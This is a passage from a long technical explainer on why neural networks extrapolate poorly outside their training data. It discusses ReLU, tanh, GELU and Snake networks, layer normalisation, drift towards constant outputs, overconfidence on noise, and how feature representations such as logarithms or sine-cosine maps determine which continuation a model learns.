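Suppose a network fits x² between −3 and 3 and has its last bend at 2.5. If the last piece meets the curve at 2.5 and at 3, it rises from 6.25 to 9, a slope of 5.5. At x = 10 the network outputs 9 + 5.5 × 7 = 47.5, while the true value is 100. The error beyond 3 is (x − 3)(x − 2.5), which grows without limit. More units or more data inside the range could move the last bend closer to 3 and bring the slope closer to 6, the slope of x² at 3, but that would only raise the output at 10 to about 51.

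With several inputs, the pieces become flat-sided regions, and in each region the network computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a straight path outwards from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. This is because there are only finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight path that leaves one cannot return to it.

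A straight continuation is correct if the true function is also straight beyond the training data. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which a ReLU network can learn from a limited range around zero and then continue with almost no error. For this to work, they say, the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must include all of the function's bends. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it trains on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

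The network's output can also bend outside the data. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained six ReLU units on the line y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. The test error fell steadily when all six bends started inside that range, but stayed higher when one started at 2, just past the last training example. That unit output zero for every training example, so gradient descent never changed its weights. For inputs above 2, it switched on and added a slope that came from its random starting weights. Marcus's copying network failed for a similar reason.

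### How soon the line begins

A finite network has a limited number of bends, so it must eventually become straight, but this could happen far beyond any input of interest. Xu and colleagues proved a stronger result, Theorem 1, about how quickly it happens. If you start at distance t from the origin in a direction v and move a further distance h in the same direction, the change in the network's output approaches β·h as t grows, where β is a constant slope for that direction. The gap between the actual slope and β shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), so at ten times the distance, the bound on the gap is a tenth as large.

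The theorem assumes a network with two layers of weights, ReLU units and squared-error loss, trained in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this idealised setting, the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Each weight then barely moves, and training is equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression. The prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum over the training inputs xₙ, Σ cₙK(x, xₙ), where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are to the network.

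An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many bends, so there may be no last bend after which its output is a straight line. The output still straightens far from the origin, and a rough calculation shows why. Along direction v, a unit with weights w and bias b bends at t = −b/(w·v), so it bends far from the origin only if w·v is very small compared with b. If both come from the same bell curve centred on zero, the share of units that bend beyond distance t is about 1/(πt), which is 3% for t = 10 and 0.3% for t = 100.

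Xu and colleagues then tested finite networks with two or four layers and various widths, learning rates and batch sizes, in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded the network's outputs at regular steps outwards from the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. According to the main text, R² was always above 0.99, but according to the appendix, it was above 0.99 in more than 96% of the results. A straight line fitted to a parabola over a similar distance would have an R² of only about 0.95, so most of the networks became close to linear almost as soon as they left the data.

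This prevents the networks from extrapolating most curved functions. They failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which increases linearly in every direction from the origin.

### The directions that training must cover

A ReLU network may extrapolate wrongly even when the true function is a straight line. Suppose the true function is y = x and every training input is positive. The functions x, |x| and max(0, x) all fit the data exactly, and a ReLU network can represent all three, but they give different outputs for every negative input. Ordinary linear regression does not have this problem because it can fit only one slope.

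Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for avoiding the problem. The true function must be a weighted sum of the features, g(x) = β·x, and the support must contain a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as the surface of a sphere or cube around it. Under the same NTK assumptions, the network's output then converges to β·x for every input as the number of training examples grows. With d features, just 2d examples suffice in principle if they lie in opposite pairs along d perpendicular directions. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by computing the predictions of an infinitely wide network for 100 such training sets, and found only rounding error.

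Xu and colleagues also tested the condition on finite networks with 1, 2 or 32 input features. In one version, the training inputs filled a cube around the origin that extended 5 or 10 units in each direction, and the test inputs came from cubes that extended 20 or 50 units. The networks extrapolated well. The researchers then kept the test data the same but removed directions from the training data, either by fixing the first feature at 0.1 or by making one or more features always positive or always negative. The errors were then much larger.

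These results complicate the geometric account. The test inputs were outside the support in every version of the experiment, and many were several times further from the origin than any training input. The network's success depended on which directions the training data covered, as well as on how far away the test inputs were. It also depended on the true function, since covering every direction does not help a ReLU network continue a parabola.

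The condition matters in practice because many quantities, such as doses, masses and prices, are never negative, so training data made up of them cover only some of the directions from the origin. Subtracting the average from each feature and from the output, a common step before training, moves the origin into the middle of the data, which may then cover the missing directions. This step cannot help with a feature that never varied, because the data contain no information about its effect.

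### Curves that level off

Tanh units behave differently because each one flattens out. The difference between tanh z and 1 is less than 2e^(−2z), which shrinks exponentially as z grows. Far from the data, the first layer's outputs are almost constant, so those of every later layer are too. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) state this for networks with one input and one output, using either tanh or sigmoid units (the sigmoid is a similar S-shaped curve from 0 to 1). If b is the upper end of the training range, the network's output f(x) satisfies |f(x) − f∞| ≤ Ce^(−κ(x − b)) for large x, where f∞, C and κ are constants. The same holds below the range, usually with different constants.

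The constants depend on the trained weights, so the output may keep changing for some distance before it levels off. A tanh unit with a weight of 0.01 and no bias is still almost a straight line at x = 10. The final level can also be a poor prediction. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training value was 9. The newsgroup advice to expect at best a flat line at the last training value was right about the flatness, but the network can level off at a different value.

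GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. When a GELU network is fitted to x², its output usually keeps growing in both directions. Each unit approaches a sloping line on one side and zero on the other, but the fit usually needs some units that rise to the right and others that rise to the left. Rocha and colleagues measured final slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left in a network with 64 units. At x = 200 it output about 1,100, while the true value was 40,000. Of 15 networks of different widths, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. In the other one, every unit rose to the right, so the output levelled off on the left.

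Dakhmouche and Gorji wanted to improve long-range forecasts, where simple linear or seasonal rules can beat large neural networks. They argue that a network extrapolates badly when its building blocks are too similar, and measure similarity by the differential equations the blocks satisfy. Their modified network adds several sigmoid networks of different depths. The table gives its mean squared error beyond the training range.

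| Function | Standard network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The modified network did better on three of the functions, but its error on tanh was about four times as large. A standard sigmoid network is already well suited to tanh because both level off. On electricity data, the modified network's error was 23% lower for the shortest forecast window but only 1% lower for the longest.

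Dakhmouche and Gorji's theorem still applies to their new design, because each of the smaller networks levels off and so their sum does too. The modified network may follow a sine wave for a while beyond the data, but not indefinitely. Xu and colleagues found more generally that a network extrapolates well when its activation function resembles the true function. For example, two-layer networks with squaring units continued quadratics correctly, but four-layer ones failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Periodic features apply the same idea to waves.

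### Layer normalisation

The output of a ReLU network can also level off if the network includes layer normalisation, a common step that replaces each value z in a layer with (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's values. If an input far from the origin becomes a thousand times larger, the first layer's values, μ and σ all become about a thousand times larger too, so the normalised values hardly change.

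Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The paper's specific bound cannot be right, because doubling every training output doubles the network's predictions but raises the bound by only about 41%. The output is still bounded, though, because a standard argument from kernel regression gives a bound that scales correctly, M√(Cn/λ), where M is the largest training output in absolute value, n is the number of examples, C is the largest value of K(x, x), and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs.

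Whether levelling off helps depends on the task. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a measure of structural deviation in proteins. They used only proteins whose surface area, one of the input features, was below 20,000 square ångströms, and tested the networks on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for a standard ReLU network, which made more extreme predictions. All of them scored about 0.6 on smaller proteins. But when the training data lay on a straight line, the standard network continued the line, while the predictions of the networks with layer normalisation flattened out and were worse.

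### Distorted photographs

An image cannot move away from the data indefinitely, because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness. It can still become very unlike the training images through noise, blur, rotation or a change of style. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs of this kind became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often moved towards a constant. The constant was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

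f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss and the yᵢ are the correct outputs for the N training examples. With squared-error loss, f* is the average training output, so a network that estimates ages from faces would return the average age. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, f* is the share of training examples in each category. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so f* gives each a probability of 10%.

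Kang and colleagues tested this with out-of-distribution inputs from eight datasets. They added noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 photographs, and blurred the faces in an age-estimation dataset. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the test images were sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects. For networks trained on product photographs of household items, they were clip art and paintings. Two other datasets contained new subtypes of familiar categories, such as kinds of animal that were not in the training data. The remaining two were skin images from patients in other countries and Amazon reviews by new reviewers.

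They measured the size of each change with an OOD score. For images, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training images from the test images, using features from a separate, pretrained network. The score is the average probability the classifier gives, across the test images, that an image came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution. This held for image and text networks, and for three loss functions.

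Kang and colleagues point out that the score can be high even for images the network would handle well, such as a test set made up of one familiar type of training image. The score also describes a whole set of images, so it can't be used to identify which individual predictions to distrust. The review test may have exaggerated the effect, because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and less certain outputs are closer to the constant.

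### Why the outputs drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the networks' representations. A layer takes a representation φ and computes Wφ + b, where W contains its weights and b its biases. In a trained network, W produces large outputs for only a few directions of φ. The representations of training images lie mostly in those directions, and those of distorted images less so. Wφ is therefore smaller for distorted images, and the difference grows through the later layers until the biases determine most of the output.

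This would explain a drift towards some constant, but not why that constant is sensible. The researchers calculated what each network would output if Wφ were zero at one of its last layers, which is a form of activation intervention. The result was close to the optimal constant solution. The biases can produce this solution. For example, if 80% of a two-category classifier's training examples belong to the first category, final biases of ln 0.8 and ln 0.2 give probabilities of exactly 80% and 20% when nothing else contributes to the output.

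Shrinking outputs alone could make a classifier look uncertain, so the researchers also trained networks to predict a number and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The predicted variance rose on distorted images, as expected if the network is moving towards the optimal constant solution rather than towards zero. The researchers found the same patterns in networks with and without normalisation layers. They proved a version of the shrinking result for simplified ReLU networks, in which training makes each layer respond almost entirely to a single direction.

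A designer can use the drift to make a network more cautious. Kang and colleagues gave a network 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always giving the same answer earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. A network trained to predict these points declined more often as the images became more distorted. A standard classifier, which had not been trained to predict the value of declining, almost never declined, although its outputs also drifted towards a constant.

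Outputs did not always move towards the constant. When the researchers altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier (an adversarial attack), the representations became larger and the outputs moved away from the constant. The age-estimation network's predictions moved towards the constant on blurred faces but not on faces with scattered black and white specks. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. In both cases the network responded strongly to something in the unfamiliar images, and a measure of how unusual the images were would not have predicted the result.

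The largest networks in the study were ResNet50, an image classifier, and DistilBERT, a compact language model. Both are far smaller than today's leading models, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the leading models behave the same way. Rocha and colleagues add that a constant output can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong one, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible value in the middle of the range.

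### How confidence can grow instead

Hein and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, proving that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some category if one multiplies nearly any input by a large enough number. A classifier converts its scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities using softmax, which divides e^(fₖ), for each category k, by the sum of these terms over all categories. Once the scaled input has reached its final region, each score changes linearly with the scaling factor, so the gap between the highest score and the next keeps growing. If there are two categories and the gap is a tenth of the scaling factor, scaling by 10 gives the leading category a probability of 73%, and scaling by 100 gives it 99.995%. The proof requires that no two categories have identical weights in the final region, which is almost always true in practice.

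The results are compatible because scaling changes the size of an input, while distortion mostly changes its direction. This is clearest in a ReLU network without biases, the type that Kang and colleagues used in most of their theory. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If a distortion reduced all the scores to a tenth of their former size, making the distorted image ten times brighter would restore them. Kang and colleagues limit the size of the input in their proofs, while Hein and colleagues let it grow without limit in their theorem. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

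Their experiments partly support both sides. They measured confidence, the probability of the most likely category, on real test images and on images of smoothed random noise. They also adjusted the noise images to make the classifier as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Training images | Confidence on real test images | Confidence on noise | Confidence on adjusted noise |
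|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Confidence was lower on ordinary noise than on real images, which is consistent with the later findings of Kang and colleagues. But it was still far above the confidence of the constant solution, which is about 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. A classifier that is 82.5% confident about random noise has moved only a small part of the way toward that solution.

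Hein and colleagues then scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was only 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. This pushed many pixels beyond the allowed range, so they cut those values back to the maximum. The classifiers were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting valid images. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a uniform noise image end up at the maximum, leaving an almost blank white picture. Limiting pixel brightness is therefore not enough to make a network's output drift towards a constant, because the kind of distortion also matters.

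Rocha and colleagues explain the conflict differently. They suggest that networks drift towards a constant because softmax limits their outputs and normalisation limits their internal values, while networks without these limits diverge. This can only be part of the explanation, because Kang and colleagues also found the drift with squared-error loss, which places no limit on the output, and saw representations shrink in networks without normalisation. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but they can still approach 1, as they did in Hein and colleagues' experiments.

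Training can reduce the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, adjusted them to raise the network's confidence, and trained the network to give every category the same probability on them. On CIFAR-10, this lowered confidence on ordinary noise from 82.5% to 10% without increasing the error on real images. Scaling up the pixel values could still make the network almost certain, but the typical factor needed was now 45.3, and only 3.4% of the images kept a confidence above 95% after the researchers cut the values back to the valid range. They also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. Units in these networks respond to the distance between an input and a training example, and their responses fade to zero far from the data, so every category gets the same probability there. These networks behave as the geometric account would suggest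 because they are designed to respond to distance.

### Digits and letters the network never saw

Distance can also be measured by how training on one example affects the prediction for another. Suppose gradient descent takes a small step to correct the error on a training example x′. The step changes the weights in proportion to ∇f(x′), the list of rates at which the output for x′ changes with each weight. The output for another input x then changes in proportion to

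K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This is the gradient kernel. Correcting the prediction for x′ also changes the prediction for x if K is large, but not if K is zero. Adding up the training steps gives Pedro Domingos's formula, in which the final output for x is its starting output plus a contribution from each training example. Each contribution depends on the errors on that example during training and on its kernel value with x. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to the randomised forms of gradient descent that people use in practice. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though most of their image experiments used ReLU networks.

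Inputs that are close in ordinary coordinates can be far apart under this kernel. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to separate points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disc. A point's nearest neighbours in the plane came from both categories, but after training, its nearest neighbours under the kernel came mostly from its own category. This result supports the representational account over one based on raw distance, at least for inputs like those in training.

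The kernel showed much less structure for new kinds of input. The researchers trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then used UMAP to map the gradients for all ten digits in two dimensions. Only the digits from training formed separate groups. Even 7s, which can look like 1s, had no clear group. The map shows how the network represents these digits rather than how accurately it classifies them, since the training data included no examples labeled 7.

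A network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognised the printed digits 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, but was poor at 6, 7 and 9. It tended to be more accurate where the kernel values between printed and handwritten digits were higher. The test used only ten printed images of each digit, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. For the letters M, N, U, V and A, the kernel values with every handwritten digit were low.

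The formula also suggests another reason for the drift towards a constant. A bias added at the end of a network shifts the output equally for every input, so it always contributes 1 to the kernel, however unfamiliar the input is. If an input has nothing else in common with the training examples, training can change its output only through this bias. The output is then its random starting value plus a shift that is the same for all such inputs. Whether that shift brings the output near the optimal constant solution depends on the value the bias reaches during training. Kang and colleagues could establish that value for their networks only by measuring it.

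## A sine wave or a polynomial: why the data cannot choose the continuation

A tanh network trained on one cycle of a sine wave cannot continue the wave indefinitely, because tanh units flatten out. But the training data do not show that the wave continues. Infinitely many functions pass through the same points and differ elsewhere, and a learner can choose between them only with an assumption that did not come from the data. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Aguilar and colleagues studied it with a sine wave and a polynomial that approximates the wave.

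### Two curves that agree on the data

The function sin x equals an infinite sum of powers of x. Keeping the terms up to x⁹ gives the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial:

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the two curves are almost the same, with a largest gap of about 0.007 at the ends. Further out they separate quickly. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is 11.9 at 2π and 796 at 3π.

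Aguilar and colleagues call two processes P₁ and P₂ observationally equivalent on a training window W if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is within some tolerance ε_W:

√E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²] ≤ ε_W

For the sine and the polynomial, this difference is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the typical size of the sine. Over the test range, from π to 3π, it is about 230. Other functions match the sine exactly inside the window, such as the function that equals sin x up to π and sin x + (x − π)² after that.

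### What noise and sample size allow

Suppose someone measures one of the two curves at n random points in the window. Each measurement includes random error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The person knows both formulas and has to say which curve produced the data. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues limits how well any method can do. For at least one of the two curves, the probability of a correct answer is no higher than

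Φ(√n · ε_W / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. The proof starts from the best possible method, which picks the curve with the smaller total squared distance to the measurements. Its success depends on how far apart the curves are across all n points, compared with the noise. The distance grows with √n · ε_W. If that is tiny compared with σ, the limit is close to Φ(0), which is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

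With 128 measurements and σ = 0.1, the limit on accuracy in telling the sine from the polynomial is 54%. Raising it to 95% takes about 42,000 measurements. If two curves match exactly in the window, ε_W is zero and the limit stays at 50% regardless of the number of measurements.

Cross-validation does not solve this problem. It fits each candidate model to part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. All the parts come from the same window, so the scores are calculated from the same n measurements, and the proposition covers every such calculation. Assuming that the true function is smooth doesn't help either, because both curves are smooth.

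At x = 5, past the edge of the window, the two curves differ by about 1.05, more than ten times the noise in the example above, so a single measurement there would almost certainly distinguish them. The same formula applies outside the window, with the larger gap in place of ε_W.

Aguilar and colleagues tested this advice on 200 slightly noisy measurements of a sine wave between −π and 0. They compared four sets of features for linear regression: sine and cosine, powers of x up to 7, powers of x up to 9, and x alone. Cross-validation chose sine and cosine in 81.3% of 300 trials and one of the two sets of powers in the rest. Scoring the candidates on 100 extra measurements between 0 and π selected sine and cosine every time.

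That extra strip was as wide as the training window. With a strip 5% as wide as the window, the choice was right in 77% to 90% of trials, depending on the number of measurements. With a strip less than 1% as wide, the choice was right less often than cross-validation's. The trials are also a weak test of the proposition, because the noise was low enough to tell the candidates apart using only the data in the window. And since a sine wave produced the data in every trial, a method that always chose the sine and cosine would have had a perfect score too.

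### The same data with different inputs

The main experiment had no noise, so Proposition 1 sets no useful limit on it, and someone who knew both formulas could have told the curves apart. The experiment tests which continuation each model produces without being given the candidate formulas. Aguilar and colleagues trained a feedforward network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on 128 points of the sine, then tested it between π and 3π. One version received x as input, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x).

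They ran the same comparison on three other models. TabPFN is a pretrained network that reads a table of examples and predicts new rows without changing its weights. TimesFM is a pretrained network that forecasts time series. SINDy looks for a short formula, here a polynomial of degree nine or less in its inputs. The table gives each model's average error in the test range as a percentage of the sine's average size, so always predicting zero would score 100%.

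| Model | Input x | Input (sin x, cos x) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| SINDy | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

Inside the training window, the feedforward network's error was 0.3% with either input. Outside it, the network given x matched neither the sine nor the polynomial, missing the polynomial by 100.6%. Training the same network on points from the polynomial hardly changed its errors in the test range, which were 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial. Its predictions there depended more on its tanh units levelling off than on which curve had produced the data.

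TimesFM had a different bias. It continued the sine wave fairly well from x, but it also produced a sine wave when its data came from the polynomial. Its pretraining probably included many series with daily or yearly cycles.

These results support the representational account. The test values of x lie outside the support, the convex hull and the bounding box of the training data, but when each is represented as (sin x, cos x), it falls on a circle that the training inputs already cover. Only the representation of the examples changed. TabPFN is the clearest case because its weights stayed the same too.

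The map also makes the task very easy, since sin x is one of the two features and the model only has to copy it. A harder version used the target sin x · cos 2x and the features sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. No weighted sum of these features equals the target, and linear regression had an error of about 82%. A network can combine features nonlinearly, and its error was 2.5%. Mapping new inputs onto old ones therefore helped even when the network still had to learn how to combine the features.

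However, an input's position on the circle doesn't show whether the map is right, because every value of x lands on the circle whatever the true function is. If the true function had been the polynomial, the predictions from (sin x, cos x) would have been off by 99.8%, even though every test input lay among the training inputs on the circle. Using the map means assuming that the process repeats every 2π. Position in a representation is a good guide to accuracy only if that kind of assumption is true.

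A slightly wrong assumption can be hard to notice. In a related task with two angles as inputs, Aguilar and colleagues mapped the angles to waves whose frequency was 10% too low. This map looked better than the correct one on familiar inputs, with an error of 0.004 compared with 0.008. On new inputs, its error rose to 0.258, while the correct map's was still 0.008. With four angles, applying the correct map to only one, two or three of them gave errors between 0.50 and 0.60, worse than the 0.35 from using no map. Letting training find the frequency also worked poorly, giving an error of 0.736 for a single angle, compared with 0.004 for the correct map.

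The training data also have to cover the new representation. When the output depended on the product of the sines of four angles, a network with the correct map had an R² of only 0.66 on new inputs when trained on 256 examples, and 0.99 when trained on 625. Each additional angle roughly quadrupled the number of examples needed. With eight angles, training on 65,536 examples gave an R² of only 0.86.

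### An earlier attempt: waves inside the units

Before this work, researchers had tried building the assumption of repetition into the network's units. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that ReLU and tanh networks cannot continue a periodic function, and proposed an activation function called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a

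The number a sets the frequency of Snake's ripples. Units that compute a plain sine are hard to train, because they rise and fall repeatedly and gradient descent gets stuck in poor solutions. Snake ripples but never decreases, because its slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is never negative. A Snake network trained on part of a sine wave continued it at the right frequency but with slightly the wrong height. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any continuous periodic function along the whole line, though training may not find that network.

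The choice of a affects what the network learns. On the sum of a slow wave and a faster, smaller one, a network with a = 1 learned only the slow wave, as if the faster one were noise, while a network with a = 16 seemed to learn both. Ziyin and colleagues found that values from 5 to 50 tended to work well for tasks where they expected repetition.

Assuming that the pattern repeats helped when the process did repeat. One network that made this assumption trained on 25 measurements of a person's body temperature over ten days, with none taken between midnight and 8 a.m. It predicted a daily low at about 4 a.m., which matches what is known about the body. ReLU and tanh networks predicted temperatures above 39 °C twenty days after the data ended.

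Ziyin and colleagues also applied Snake to a US stock index, using daily values from 1995 to January 2020. On the next four months, which included the COVID-19 crash, Snake had the lowest error of the nine methods they compared and was the only one to predict a recession. They suggested it had learned the economic cycle, which they put at eight to ten years, but 25 years of data contain only about three such cycles. The model then forecast a global recession from May 2020 until about early 2022, but US share prices were back at record levels by August 2020.

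### When the right features are not enough

The map to a circle is unusual because it places every new input among the training inputs. Many useful maps don't, including one that Aguilar and colleagues tested with the functions x² and 4^(x − 1). These functions are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The researchers trained on 150 noisy points between 1 and 2 and tested from 2 to 10.

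Taking logarithms turns each function into a straight line, but in different coordinates. The logarithm of x² is 2 log x, which is linear in log x, and the logarithm of 4^(x − 1) is (x − 1) log 4, which is linear in x. In both cases the model predicts log y, and the researchers convert its predictions back to y. The table shows the errors of linear regression in the test range, measured against each function.

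| Source of the data | Input to the regression | Error against x² | Error against 4^(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log x | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | x | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x − 1) | log x | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x − 1) | x | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The function that the regression continued depended on the choice of input and hardly at all on which function had produced the data. With x as the input, the regression predicted the exponential about equally well from either function's points.

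Neural networks failed even when given the correct logarithms. On x², the logarithms reduced the feedforward network's error only from 85.1% to 83.3%, and they increased TabPFN's from 80.3% to 85.4%. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test, so the model still has to continue a straight line beyond the training range. Linear regression does that automatically, but a tanh network levels off and TabPFN stays near the training outputs. ReLU networks continue in straight lines and might have done better, but all the feedforward networks in these comparisons used tanh units.

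The same pattern appeared in two scientific problems. The first was a simulated chemical reaction, in which the rate of change of one substance's concentration x₁ depends on another's, x₂:

dx₁/dt = F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂

F, B and R are constants, and a matching equation holds for x₂. The models were trained on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 and tested on the rest of the range from 0 to 2. The "right features" were 1, x₁ and x₁x₂, which turn the equation into a weighted sum.

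The second problem used real planets outside the solar system. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period T from its average distance a from its star and the star's mass M. In suitable units, its logarithmic form is log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M. The models trained on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance and were tested on 481 planets further out, up to 20 times that distance.

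| Problem | Network, raw inputs | Network, right features | Linear regression, right features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| Chemical reaction | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Orbital periods | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

Linear regression succeeded on inputs that remained outside the training range in the chosen coordinates, so closeness to the training data cannot explain its success. The representation helped by turning the true relation into one that the model could extend beyond that range. For the planets, the regression estimated the two exponents as 1.493 and −0.493, almost exactly the values in Kepler's law. Leaving out the star's mass raised the regression's error from 3.8% to 21.2%.

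Both problems have limits as tests. The chemistry data were simulated without noise, and the features were the terms of the equation that generated the data. For the planets, Aguilar and colleagues chose the features from a law that astronomers have known for centuries. Astronomers also often use this law to calculate a planet's distance when they know its period, so some of the catalogue may fit the law because it was calculated that way.

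### DNA and tissue samples

In two other scientific tests, networks did much better in new settings when they had suitable features. Aguilar and colleagues trained small networks, similar in style to language models, to decide whether a stretch of 300 DNA letters came from a protein-coding region. They trained the networks on DNA from baker's yeast and tested them on DNA from five other organisms. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one, so guessing scores 0.5.

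Some networks received features based on the genetic code. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, some of which mean "stop", so coding regions have a pattern that repeats every three letters and few stops in the middle. The features measured this pattern, counted the stops, and recorded which amino acids the DNA would produce. Networks with all these features scored between 0.750 and 0.960 on the five new organisms, while the standard networks scored between 0.445 and 0.824. The standard networks did worse than guessing on the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, whose DNA has an unusual mix of letters. This bacterium was also the hardest organism for the networks with the extra features.

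However, the features also raised the score on yeast itself, from 0.745 or 0.776 to 0.962. In the sine experiment, two networks fitted the familiar data equally well and differed only outside it. Here the features improved predictions on both yeast and new organisms, so this test is weaker evidence about which continuation a network follows when several fit the data equally well.

The last test used microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some with tumours. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes the colours. A ResNet-18 network trained on images from three hospitals had an AUC of 0.998 on new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.754 on images from another hospital. Aguilar and colleagues then used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to adjust the colours in every image, and retrained the network. The AUC on images from the other hospital rose to 0.984.

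The adjustment also moved the new images' average colour closer to the training average, from 3.0 standard deviations away to 0.4. Giving each colour channel the same mean and spread in every image worked just as well, with an AUC of 0.987, so the physics was not essential. Applying the same random colour change to every image left the differences between hospitals in place, and the AUC fell to 0.631. This suggests that a map can work without describing the true process in detail, if it removes a difference that has nothing to do with the answer.

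### Does a model have to match the process?

Rocha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model can generalise outside its training distribution only if it has a representation "structurally equivalent" to the data-generating process. They mean that the parts of the representation, and the operations that combine them, correspond to those of the process and preserve its relations for every allowed input. A program that computes x² by multiplying x by itself meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a ReLU network that fits x² between −3 and 3 does not, however small its error in that range.

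The condition, which they call exactness at inference, applies only to the finished model, so training can involve any amount of approximation. They cite a system by Evans and Grefenstette that uses gradient descent to search for logical rules, then discards the network and keeps only the rules. The program it learned from the integers 0 to 6 worked on integers of any size. Exactness also does not require yes-or-no answers, since a correctly calculated probability counts as exact.

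Rocha and colleagues' main evidence is that ReLU networks continue |x| correctly but fail to continue x². They call |x| their positive control, a case where the thesis predicts success. They argue that if too little data or poor training caused the failures, the failures should be spread fairly evenly across functions. Instead, success depends on whether the network can represent the true function.

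Another experiment used the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. One group of networks received only r, which guarantees the same output in every direction. At angles missing from the training data, their error was 0.046, about the same as on inputs similar to the training data. At distances outside the training data, it was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks that received both coordinates. The design of the r-only networks was enough to predict which kind of new input would cause trouble, because it made them exactly independent of direction but left them to learn the effect of distance by fitting the data.

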